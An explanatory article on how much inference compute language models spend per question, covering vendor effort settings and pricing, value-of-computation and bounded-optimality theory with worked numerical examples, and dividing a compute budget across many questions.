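# How Much Inference Compute a Question Deserves, and What That Means for Safety

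## What does it mean for a model to think more or less about a question?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, each time predicting what should come next. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, or punctuation marks. *Gemini API Pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide for software developers, estimates that a token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a 500-word page is about 670 tokens. Each token requires another pass through the model's network, which takes time and electricity on expensive chips. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while answering.

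The same model can use very different amounts of compute on the same question. Given an arithmetic problem, it can write the answer immediately, or it can first write several pages of working in which it tries a method, finds a mistake and starts again. This working is called the chain of thought, and the tokens in it are called reasoning tokens. Writing it out helps because each new token depends on the text before it, so later steps can use intermediate results, much as a person does long division better on paper.

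In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs such an intermediate trace, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. The same caution applies to "thinking", the word the companies prefer. OpenAI popularised these models with o1 in 2024, and about four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a recipe for training one. By July 2026 OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 in three sizes, each with five or six settings for reasoning effort.

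How much a model thinks affects price and accuracy. It also matters for safety because it affects how often the model gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt, how much of its reasoning an overseer can read, and whether a safety test result from one thinking setting holds at another.

Users pay for reasoning tokens whether or not they see them. According to OpenAI's reasoning guide for developers, its API (the interface other programs use to call the model) hides the reasoning text but bills it at the output rate. A single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Google also charges one price for "response and reasoning", and returns a summary of the thoughts to developers who ask for it.

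### One long chain or several at once

A model can use more compute on a question in two ways. In sequential thinking, it writes one longer chain in which each step can build on earlier ones. In parallel thinking, it makes several attempts at the same question, and one is then chosen by a vote, an automatic check, or the model itself after reading them all. Google's Deep Think mode uses parallel thinking to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*).

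Suppose a model makes N attempts at a question in parallel. Each attempt is T tokens long and is written at s tokens per second, and each token costs p. The attempts cost N × T × p in total and take about T/s seconds, plus the time needed to choose among them. A single chain of N × T tokens costs the same but takes N times as long to write.

When a model makes several attempts in parallel, no attempt can build on another. If each attempt is right with probability q, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of N is right with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.3 and eight attempts, that is 94 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because attempts from one model tend to share its blind spots. Even when one of the attempts is right, a majority vote can still choose a more common wrong answer.

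### Who sets the amount, and what they know

A thinking budget is a numerical limit on reasoning tokens. For the older Gemini 2.5 models, Google Cloud's *Thinking* gives a range of 128 to 32,768 tokens for Pro and up to 24,576 for Flash, where a budget of zero turns thinking off. If the developer doesn't specify a budget, the model sets its own, up to 8,192 tokens. This budget is a soft limit, while the separate cap on total output is hard. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that the cap does not change how the model allocates its thinking, so a model that reaches it mid-thought stops, and the customer can be billed for the thinking but get an empty reply. OpenAI advises newcomers to leave at least 25,000 tokens of room. A developer usually sets the budget once for a whole application, knowing the typical traffic and what the business can pay but not the individual question.

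An effort setting replaces the number with a label such as low, medium or high. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) announced Google's move to labels with Gemini 3. A label is a looser control than a number. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as relative allowances with no guaranteed token count, and Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Models learn to respond to the signal in training. The developer or the user can pick the label, and otherwise the company sets it through the default.

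Only the user knows how much depends on the answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose may be curious or may be about to take the drug. Users know much less about how much thinking each setting provides. In a thread about GPT-5.2 Pro on OpenAI's community forum, one user asked whether ChatGPT's two options meant medium and high or high and extra high. The thread closed automatically after 24 hours with no answer. Google's consumer app now has low, medium and high levels in place of its former "Extended Thinking" option, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026). The app's users mostly aren't charged directly for more thinking, but Android Authority warned in June that the extended option was likely to use up their allowance faster.

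Under adaptive thinking, the model decides at each turn whether to reason and for how long. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends it for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, and *Adaptive thinking*, from AWS, the Amazon division that resells Claude, describes it as reliably better than a fixed budget. This approach is attractive because the model has access to the question and, once it starts reasoning, to its partial work, which is the best available evidence of how hard the question is. However, it lacks information about the user's deadline and the consequences of a mistake unless the prompt mentions them.

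A router is a component that sends each query to a faster or slower model or mode. The company that runs the router, or a developer who has built one, controls that choice. A router normally has to choose before work on the question begins, so it estimates difficulty from the query itself. The company also knows how busy its machines are and how much each answer costs, and either factor can determine the choice regardless of difficulty. Beebom Gadgets reported in 2026 that the Gemini app would switch models automatically when demand for the Pro model was very high. Under that rule, the same question can go to a different model at a busy hour even though its difficulty hasn't changed.

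In practice, these controls work together. A user chooses "high", the model adapts within that setting, and a hard cap limits both. But the user knows the stakes, the model has the best evidence of difficulty, and the company knows its costs, so none of them has all the relevant information.

### The settings in late 2026

The table lists the controls that developers had in early December 2026. The information in the Claude rows comes from Anthropic, in the GPT row from OpenAI, and in the Gemini 4 Argon row from Google Cloud. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced that model in October as Google's latest frontier model. The details for the cheaper Hydrogen come from Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026). "Xhigh" means extra high.

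| Model | Effort levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | a subset of the scale from minimal to max | not listed in OpenAI's guide (medium on GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

Developers can no longer turn off thinking in most of these models. GPT-5.1 did no reasoning unless a developer requested it, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, but GPT-6.2 rejects any request that sets effort to "none". Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to disable thinking, and the Gemini 4 models have dropped the "minimal" level. These changes don't guarantee that a model thinks about every question. At lower effort, Claude can skip thinking on simpler problems even though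 adaptive thinking is "always on", and Google tells developers to expect some responses with no thinking.

Default levels have moved in both directions. Anthropic lowered the default for its Opus line from high to medium with Opus 5.5, so a program that never set the level runs at medium after the upgrade. Google lowered its default from high on Gemini 3.1 Pro to medium on Argon, but raised it from medium on Gemini 3.8 Flash to high on Hydrogen. Whether low defaults serve users badly is a separate dispute.

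The same label can also mean different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5, and advises developers to run the same test tasks at every level whenever they change models. The gain from moving up a level varies too. Hydrogen scores 51 at high and 54 at xhigh on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its gain by high, and that gains above that level are uneven.

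### An easy question and a hard one

Google's documentation includes an easy example, solving x² + 4x + 4 = 0. In one sample run, an earlier Gemini model used 1,525 tokens, 886 of them for thinking. A summary of the thoughts from another sample shows how a model uses such tokens. The model factors the equation and finds the answer, x = −2, within a few lines. It then solves the equation again with the quadratic formula and a third time by completing the square, and finally substitutes the answer back in. At low effort, a model might skip the thinking and write only the remaining 640 or so tokens.

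The hard case is a program bug that appears only when two processes interfere with each other. The token counts are illustrative but fall within the range OpenAI gives. The model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens at low effort and 40,000 at high effort, and its answer takes 1,000 tokens either way. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists output at $20 per million tokens for Argon since 1 December and $7.50 for Hydrogen. The times assume 100 tokens a second, and the prompt is too short to make much difference.

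| Question and effort | Reasoning tokens | Total tokens | Argon | Hydrogen | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation, low | 0 | 640 | $0.013 | $0.005 | 6 seconds |
| Equation, high | 886 | 1,525 | $0.031 | $0.011 | 15 seconds |
| Program fault, low | 3,000 | 4,000 | $0.08 | $0.03 | 40 seconds |
| Program fault, high | 40,000 | 41,000 | $0.82 | $0.31 | 7 minutes |

For the equation, high effort on Argon costs less than two cents extra, and the model uses it to confirm three times an answer that was already right. One user would never notice the difference, but a company that answers a million such questions a day would pay about $17,700 a day for it. For the program fault, the extra 74 cents is far less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time, so it is worth paying if the longer chain finds a fault that the shorter one would have missed. Eight parallel attempts at high effort would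 cost about $6.60 and still take roughly seven minutes, plus the time to choose among them.

### Why effort changes what an agent does

An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It reads a file, runs a command or searches the web, then uses the result to choose its next step. For an agent, effort controls more than the length of the chain of thought. Anthropic applies the setting to every token the model writes, including the tokens it uses to decide on and make tool calls. At low effort, Claude makes fewer calls, combines several operations into one, and acts without first setting out a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, effort also affects how many files the company's coding agent reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before checking in with the user.

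Each step adds to the cost, even without extra reasoning, because the model processes all the accumulated text again. An agent that takes 40 steps with 50,000 tokens of files and results in its context processes two million input tokens. On Argon, that costs $8 at the full rate of $4 per million, or 40 cents if all of it comes from the cache, a store of text the system has already processed. The model can also think between steps, so each extra step can add reasoning tokens. Anthropic suggests the xhigh setting for jobs that take over half an hour and have token budgets in the millions.

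Developers can vary the amount of thinking within one job. For example, they can change Fable 5.2's effort level in the middle of a conversation. According to Digital Matters, Google suggests using its Carbon model to plan a hard task and the cheaper Hydrogen to carry it out.

Both low and high effort have benefits and drawbacks for a person supervising an agent. At low effort, Claude is more likely to ask for missing context than to spend tokens finding it, which keeps the person involved. But Anthropic warns that, with long agent prompts, low effort also makes its small model Haiku 5.5 more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. At high effort, the agent reads and tests more, but it also does more before anyone reviews its work.

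## When is another step of thinking worth its cost?

Another step of thinking is worth taking when the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time and compute the step uses. Computer scientists formalized this idea long before anyone could apply it to language models. The usual reference, *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treats each computation as an action that uses resources. Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason, which mostly means choosing what to compute next and when to stop and act.

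De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write Russell and Wefald's value of computation (VOC) like this:

VOC(c, b) = E[ max_a′ E(U(a′) | b′) − max_a E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

- b is the current belief state: the probabilities the agent now assigns to whatever it is unsure about.
- c is the computation under consideration, such as checking one line of a proof.
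- b′ is the belief state after c. The agent can't know b′ beforehand, only how probable each possible b′ is, and the outer E averages over those possibilities.
- a and a′ are actions open to the agent once it stops thinking, and U is the utility of an action, meaning how good its result is.
- E(U(a) | b) is the utility the agent expects from action a, given belief b. The "max" picks the action for which this is highest.
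- cost(c) is the price of the computation in time, money or energy, in the same units as U.

The value of computation (VOC) is the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost of the computation. The agent performs the computation with the highest VOC. If no computation has a positive VOC, it stops and acts.

A computation can fail this test by taking more time than it is worth or by being unable to change the choice. Liu (1999) lists both failures in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, in a summary of Russell and Wefald's book. People tend to forget the second, because a computation can be very informative and still not change the choice. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011), which concerns programs that solve constraint problems such as timetabling, shows this with a version of the formula. For each possible outcome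 of the computation, the formula uses the new belief to value both the new best action and the old one, then takes the difference. The difference is zero when the old action is still best, so only outcomes that would change the action add to the computation's value.

### A model that is 70 per cent sure

Suppose a model has one candidate answer, with a 70 per cent chance of being right. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −L, and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 per cent when L = 1 and 90 per cent when L = 9, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

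The model can first run a strong check, such as deriving the answer again with another method. The check has a 0.6 probability of succeeding, which raises confidence to 95 per cent, and a 0.4 probability of failing, which lowers it to 32.5 per cent. These outcomes average to 70 per cent, the confidence before the check. They have to, because if the check could be expected to raise confidence on average, confidence should already have been higher.

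When L = 1, answering now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. After a successful check, answering is worth 0.90. After a failed check, it is worth −0.35, so the model abstains and scores 0. The check succeeds 60% of the time, so the average score with it is 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54. This is 0.14 more than answering now, before accounting for the compute the check uses. The shortcut gives the same figure. Only a failed check changes the model's action, which happens 40% of the time, and abstaining then saves 0.35, for an average gain of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

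When L = 9, answering now is worth −2.0, so the model abstains. It still abstains if the check fails, but if the check succeeds, which has probability 0.6, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. The check is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, more than twice its value at L = 1, although the question and the check are the same. The check helps at L = 1 by stopping the model from giving some wrong answers, and at L = 9 by letting it give some right answers it would otherwise have withheld.

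| Penalty L | Confidence needed to answer | Best action now | Score now | Expected score with the check | Value of the check before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | answer | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | answer | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 67% | answer | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 90% | abstain | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 95% | abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stakes matter as well as difficulty, but higher stakes don't always justify more thinking. The value of this check peaks at 0.50 when L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is about 2.3. At that penalty, answering without the check and abstaining have the same expected score. The check's value falls as L rises further, and reaches zero at L = 19, where even 95 per cent confidence doesn't make answering better than abstaining. At that penalty, the model should use a better check or abstain straight away.

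The value of a check also depends on which actions are available. Suppose L = 9 and the model has to answer. Answering now scores −2.0 on average. With the check, the model scores 0.50 six times in ten and −5.75 four times in ten, which also averages −2.0. The check doesn't improve the average score because the model gives the same answer whatever the result. This assumes that a failed check doesn't turn up a better answer, which would give the model another action to switch to. A company that forbids its model to say "I don't know" therefore removes part of the reason for the model to check its work.

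A weak check moves confidence to 80 or 60 per cent with equal probability. At L = 1 it is worth nothing, because both figures are above the 50 per cent threshold and the model answers either way. It is also worth nothing at L = 9, because both are below the 90 per cent threshold and the model abstains either way. At L = 2 the threshold is 67 per cent, so the result of the check determines whether the model answers, and the check is worth 0.10.

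The weak check still provides about 0.035 bits of information about whether the answer is right, compared with 0.35 bits from the strong check. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that information gained and decision value coincide when the final output is a probability scored by a logarithmic rule, which penalises a forecast more heavily the less probability it gave to the truth. A model that has to state its confidence would therefore gain something from the weak check even at L = 1. For other kinds of decision, Tuisov shows that choosing the most informative computation can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available value, so a long chain of thought may provide a lot of information about a question without improving what the model does.

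The costs have to be in the same units as the score. Suppose a point is worth a dollar and output tokens cost $20 per million, which is Gemini 4 Argon's price. The strong check is then worth running at L = 1 if it takes fewer than 7,000 tokens, and at L = 9 if it takes fewer than 15,000. A user who is waiting for the answer would also have to add the dollar value of the delay.

Language models often violate two assumptions behind these numbers: that the probabilities are accurate, and that thinking can't hurt. A model that put 95 per cent on an answer with a true chance of 70 per cent would answer at once when L = 9, and would lose 2 points on average. Tuisov proves the second assumption only for agents that update their beliefs correctly. For them, the value of a computation, before costs, is never negative, because they can always ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway.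 A model that abandons a right answer after more thinking has not updated its beliefs correctly, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

Tuisov also limits the theory to computations that matter only through the final output and the resources they use. This fits a chain of thought about an equation better than it fits an agent, whose "check" may be a command that deletes a file or sends a message. In that case, the calculation should also include the command's effects on the world.

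### From Good and Howard to anytime algorithms

The economist Frank Knight held in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth (quoted in Thorstad 2022, *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*). The British statistician I. J. Good resolved the apparent paradox by distinguishing two standards of rationality. Type I rationality follows the rules of decision theory and ignores the time and effort that reasoning takes. Type II rationality, as Good put it in 1971, is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

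The mathematics came from a theory about buying information. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out what a decision-maker should pay to learn an uncertain fact before choosing. The amount is the difference between what the decision-maker can expect with the fact and without it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the next step as extending the theory from external information to internal information, which comes from thinking. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson made this extension in 1968, and Good independently proposed the same idea that year as a way to control the search in a chess program.

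Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied it to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no ventilator, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is put on one unnecessarily, weaning her off it may take a long time and expose her to pneumonia. These outcomes determine the probability of respiratory failure, p*, above which the doctors should use the ventilator.

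Their computer estimated the probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables. It produced an upper and a lower bound, and the gap between them halved about every 36 seconds. After 72 seconds the gap was about 0.25. Suppose the bounds were then 0.50 and 0.75 and p* was 0.40. Both bounds would be above p*, so further computing could not change the recommendation and the computer should stop. In sample runs, Horvitz and colleagues found that the estimate could cross the threshold well before the computation finished.

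Their treatment of delay is more realistic than a fixed penalty per step. Delay harms the patient only if she is in respiratory failure, so the harm from more thinking depends on the condition the computer is meant to detect. This also makes p* change over time. A developer whose product handles emergencies would need to represent these effects, which a fixed penalty per token can't do.

In 1988 Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to give an answer and gives better answers the longer it runs. Shlomo Zilberstein developed the theory further in the 1990s, expressing the quality of the answer as a function of time. If Q(t) is the expected quality after t seconds and each second of running time subtracts k from the answer's value, the program should continue while Q(t + 1) − Q(t) is greater than k. This rule works as long as each second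 improves the answer less than the one before.

A model that hits a hard cap while reasoning can return an empty reply, so a chain of thought is not automatically an anytime algorithm. The theory applies only if the system can get a usable answer from the reasoning done so far.

A system must also decide when to start thinking. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, considers a system that receives its input gradually, as a voice assistant does. Starting early leaves more time before the deadline, but the early work may turn out to be useless. In a toy example, a program reads a sports report and receives the question only at the end. It can guess the question and prepare for that, which takes between 1.75 and 2.75 seconds of processing, or it can index everything, which takes 3.25 seconds. If the guess is right 60 per cent of the time, the program answers on time 60 per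 cent of the time. If it indexes everything, it always answers on time, so the extra half second or more of processing is worthwhile if the budget allows it.

### Steps that pay only in combination

The formula at the start of this section values a computation as though the agent would stop thinking right afterwards. This is called the single-step assumption, or one-step lookahead. The full value of a computation also includes the net gain the agent could get from later computations.

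*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Russell and Wefald still used it in a program that plays Othello. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions the same way, so the advantage came from making better choices about which positions to examine.

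The assumption fails when no single step is enough to change the decision. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. The manager loses 1 point for each city evacuated and 20 for each badly hit city that was not. At first, each city has a 10 per cent chance of serious damage, so not evacuating has an expected loss of 2 points, and the manager should evacuate. The manager can run weather simulations to find out more.

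In their model, one reassuring simulation lowers the estimated risk to a city to 5 per cent. The expected loss from staying is then 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as the loss from evacuating, so this simulation alone gains nothing. A second reassuring simulation lowers the estimate to 3.3 per cent and the expected loss from staying to 0.67, which is 0.33 less than the loss from evacuating. The probability that both simulations are reassuring is 0.855, so the pair is worth about 0.28. A manager who looked only one step ahead would see no value in the first simulation and would never run the second.

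The same is true of the weak check from earlier at L = 5, where the model needs 83 per cent confidence to answer. One success raises its confidence to 80 per cent, which isn't enough, but a second raises it to 87 per cent. The two checks together are worth about 0.06. This holds only if their errors are independent. A model that rereads its own working may repeat its mistake, in which case the second success adds little.

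Hay and colleagues prove that whenever one-step lookahead favours another computation, the best possible policy would also continue, but that the best policy may still continue when one-step lookahead favours stopping. A developer could therefore trust a one-step estimate that favours more thinking, provided the estimate is accurate, but should be wary of one that favours answering now.

They also tested several policies on a choice among 25 options, each with an unknown chance of success that the program could estimate by simulation. As they lowered the cost of each simulation, the one-step policy stopped improving. It quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. Because it didn't account for the combined effect of several simulations, it stopped there however little the next one cost.

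Their alternative, the "blinkered" policy, accounts for any number of future computations, but only about one option at a time. This splits one huge problem into a small one for each option, and the policy did best of all those in the 25-option test. For the board game Go, where the program has no prior probabilities to work from, they instead used upper bounds on the value of further simulations. On a 9 × 9 board with 10,000 simulations a move, their program won 64 per cent of its games against the standard method.

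Hay and colleagues show that the average number of steps an ideal agent takes is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one step. For the model that is 70 per cent sure, knowing for certain whether its answer is right would be worth 0.30 at L = 1 and 0.70 at L = 9. If each step costs 0.01, an ideal agent therefore takes at most 30 steps on average at L = 1 and 70 at L = 9. Individual runs can be longer. Hay and colleagues give an example in which the evidence keeps returning to an even balance, so the number of steps has no upper limit, though very long runs are exponentially unlikely. In such a case, a hard cap on thinking will occasionally stop a run that should have continued.

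The value of a fallback option can change which of the other options an agent should examine first. In another of their examples, one option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5 and a steadier one is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with each option's two values equally likely. Finding out the true value of either option subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. The agent also has a fallback whose value is known. It should examine the riskier option first if the fallback is worth 0, and the steadier one first if the fallback is worth 1. Abstention is a fallback of this kind, so changing its score can change both whether a model should run a check and which check it should run.

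### The cost of deciding how much to think

Working out the value of a computation also takes computation. In principle, an agent could find the best policy by working backwards from every state its beliefs could end up in. Tuisov notes that this is generally as hard as solving the original problem, and Russell and Subramanian say in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that it is often harder.

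A planning task used by Callaway and colleagues shows how quickly computing the best policy becomes impractical. The agent must choose a path through a branching tree where each place holds a reward or a penalty, and it can pay to find out which. Each place is either unknown, known to be good, or known to be bad, so a tree of height 3, with 15 places, has about 14 million possible belief states. A tree of height 4, with 31 places, has more than 600 trillion. Callaway and colleagues could compute the best policy for heights 2 and 3, but larger trees would have taken well over six hours.

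This also raises a puzzle that philosophers call the regress problem. Thorstad illustrates it with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could choose an amount right away or deliberate first. But there are several ways to deliberate, so perhaps the person should first decide which one to use. That decision also needs a method, which has to be chosen too, and so on forever. If every choice must rest on a rational choice of how to make it, nobody can ever start deciding.

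Some theorists accept the infinite series and prove that it converges. Others show that, from some level upwards, rational deliberation always leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that these replies have people responding to long or infinite chains of decision problems, which is far from what people with limited minds do. The effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly from one level to the next, while the benefit soon shrinks. Thorstad instead judges actions separately from the deliberation behind them, so a sensible way of deciding can still lead to a poor choice.

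For an engineer, the regress is manageable. At some level the program has to stop evaluating whether to compute more and follow a fixed rule, which only has to be good enough and take little compute. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that a crude estimate of a measurement's value is often sufficient. Using such estimates greatly reduced computation with little loss in the quality of the final decisions.

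Callaway and colleagues had a program learn the rule in advance. The benefit of thinking further lies between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. Their program estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of these two, minus a penalty for computing, and learns the weights by practising on many problems. They also fitted such a mixture to the exact values in a simple stopping task. When the penalty per step was large, all the weight went to the benefit of one more step. Much of it shifted to perfect information when the penalty was small, which makes sense because an agent can then take many steps with little loss.

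On a task of choosing among two to five options, the learned policy scored 0.654 on average, against 0.660 for the best possible policy and 0.60 for one-step lookahead. Always thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20, which was worse than the 0.5 an agent would have scored by choosing without thinking, at the range of costs tested. The same thing happened in the planning task, where maximum thinking averaged −1.74 per step and the learned policy averaged 0.39.

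These are toy problems with known probabilities, and the program had an exact model of what each computation could reveal, while language models have neither. Still, in the choice among options, a rule with a few learned weights came within about one per cent of the exact solution. This is good evidence that approximation is worth trying even when the exact solution is intractable.

The analysis also included the time spent on metareasoning. In the tornado scenario, the manager has 24 hours, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The program took one to three milliseconds to choose which simulation to run next. Even at an assumed 3.6 seconds per choice, the manager lost at most one simulation and still made better decisions than by spreading the simulations evenly across the cities. The benefit depends on how long it takes to choose a simulation relative to running it.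 A language model that writes out a discussion of whether to keep thinking uses compute at the same rate for the discussion as for the thinking, so it has much less to gain.

### Bounded optimality

When the rule is learned in advance, the theory judges programs rather than individual decisions. Good's Type II rationality requires the best deliberation for each decision. Russell and Subramanian object that finding it may take an extreme amount of computation, and that an agent which considers one decision at a time could hardly ever justify settling for less. They instead call an agent bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility, in the environment it faces, of all the programs its machine can run.

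Russell and Subramanian contrast bounded optimality with calculative rationality, the standard that much of AI had been using, under which a program only has to reach the right answer eventually. A chess program can meet that standard even if it takes 10^50 times too long to move. Bounded optimality automatically accounts for time, because a program that thinks for too long, or spends too long deciding how long to think, earns less utility than a better program on the same machine. This avoids the regress because the designer has already compared the programs, so the program doesn't have to justify its way of thinking while it runs. Russell and Subramanian show that such programs can exist by constructing them for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail-sorting facility.

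A trained language model with adaptive thinking fits this description fairly well. The developer does the work once, in training, to instill a habit of thinking more about some questions than others, and the model then follows that habit without calculating a VOC each time. De Sabbata and colleagues even build a training reward from the formula.

The weakness of bounded optimality is that it depends on the environment. A program that is best on average can still be wrong about a particular question, and if the environment changes it may not even be best on average. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks where the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, so that L = 1. The model learns to answer when it is 70 per cent sure, and to skip any check that costs more than 0.14. If a hospital then uses the model where L = 9, the model should abstain at that confidence, and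 the check is worth more than twice as much as before. The model would have learned this only if the developer had varied the stakes during training and given it some way to recognise them.

### Do people think this way?

The theory can be tested on people, who do well at many hard problems despite having limited time and attention. Callaway and colleagues give the example of Garry Kasparov, who lost narrowly to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three, so he must have chosen his very selectively. Psychologists who hold a "resource-rational" view explain this selectivity as a good use of limited mental resources. They have fitted models of metareasoning to people's behaviour in various tasks, and some of their evidence suggests that people learn from experience which mental steps are worth taking.

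A well-known puzzle looks like a counterexample. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, though a few seconds of checking would show that it costs 5 cents. Thorstad reports that, on a variety of measures, people show awareness that they might be wrong, yet many of them still don't override their quick answer. Psychologists had first assumed that these people didn't notice the risk.

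That could be a failure of metareasoning, or it could be a sensible response to a puzzle where nothing depends on the answer. The theory allows for both, which makes it hard to test. A researcher can explain any hasty answer by assuming that thinking was costly enough, so the explanation means something only if they measure the cost and the stakes independently of the behaviour. The cost is much easier to measure for a language model, because every reasoning token has a price.

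## How should a limited budget be divided among many questions?

When a company answers millions of questions on a fixed number of chips, compute used on one question is unavailable for the others. The company therefore has to weigh another attempt at a question against the score that the same compute would gain elsewhere.

### One price for every question

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem like this:

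maximise the average of Acc(x, b(x)), while keeping the average of C(b(x)) at or below B

- x is a question, and b(x) is the compute it gets, such as a number of attempts.
- Acc(x, b) is the expected score on question x with compute b. Usually this is the chance of a right answer.
- C(b) is the cost of b.
- B is the average cost per question that the company can afford.

The limit B ties the questions together, so the company can't settle one without considering all the rest. The standard way round this is to replace the limit with a price. If each unit of compute costs λ, in the same units as the score, the quantity to maximise becomes the average of Acc − λC, plus a constant. Each question now has a term of its own, and the company can settle it separately:

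b*(x; λ) = argmax over b of [Acc(x, b) − λC(b)]

"Argmax" means the b that makes the bracket largest. This is the value-of-computation test again, with λ as the minimum gain that justifies another unit of compute. If each extra unit helps less than the one before, a question gets compute until its marginal gain, the amount one more unit would add to the expected score, falls to λ. The same λ must apply to every question. If one question's next attempt would gain 0.2 and another's last attempt gained only 0.1, moving an attempt from the second question to the first would raise the total.

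The company still has to find λ. Zhai and colleagues prove that raising λ never increases the average compute used per question, because a higher λ favours options that use less compute. A program can therefore try a value of λ, check whether the resulting split uses too much or too little compute, and adjust λ to fit the budget. For the model DeepSeek-V3 on competition maths, they found a λ of 0.057 when the budget averaged 1.5 attempts per question and 0.008 when it averaged three. This means an extra attempt had to add 5.7 percentage points to a question's accuracy under the tighter budget, but only 0.8 under the looser one.

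Zhai and colleagues also claim that this always solves the original problem exactly, which is slightly too strong. If the budget is two attempts and the only question can get either one or three, no penalty on compute makes the rule use exactly two. They handle such cases by choosing at random between two neighbouring splits. Over a large batch of questions, the difference is negligible.

### Six attempts at three questions

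Suppose the company has six attempts to divide among three questions and can check every answer perfectly. Each attempt has a 0.9 chance of solving the easy question, 0.3 for the medium one and 0.01 for the hard one. Another attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and k attempts have already been made, the next one raises the chance of solving the question by p(1 − p)^k.

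| Attempt | Gain on easy | Gain on medium | Gain on hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.010 |
| 2nd | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.010 |
| 3rd | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.010 |
| 4th | 0.001 | 0.103 | 0.010 |
| 5th | 0.000 | 0.072 | 0.010 |

Two attempts at each question give 0.99 + 0.51 + 0.02 = 1.52 expected solutions. Picking the six largest gains in the table gives 0.99 + 0.76 = 1.75, with two attempts at the easy question, four at the medium one and none at the hard one. Any λ between 0.072 and 0.090 produces this split.

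If the hard question is now worth 50 points and the others are still worth one, its gains are 50 times larger, starting at 0.500 and falling only to 0.480 by the fifth attempt. The six largest gains now come from one attempt at the easy question and five at the hard one, with none at the medium one. All five attempts at the hard question will fail 95 per cent of the time, and the expected number of solved questions drops from 1.75 under the previous split to 0.95. But the expected score rises from 1.75 to 3.35 points, because solving the hard question earns so many points.

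The hard question's share of the compute went from nothing to nearly everything, though its difficulty did not change. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to how much compute a question should get. The allocation should depend on how much another attempt would change the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success.

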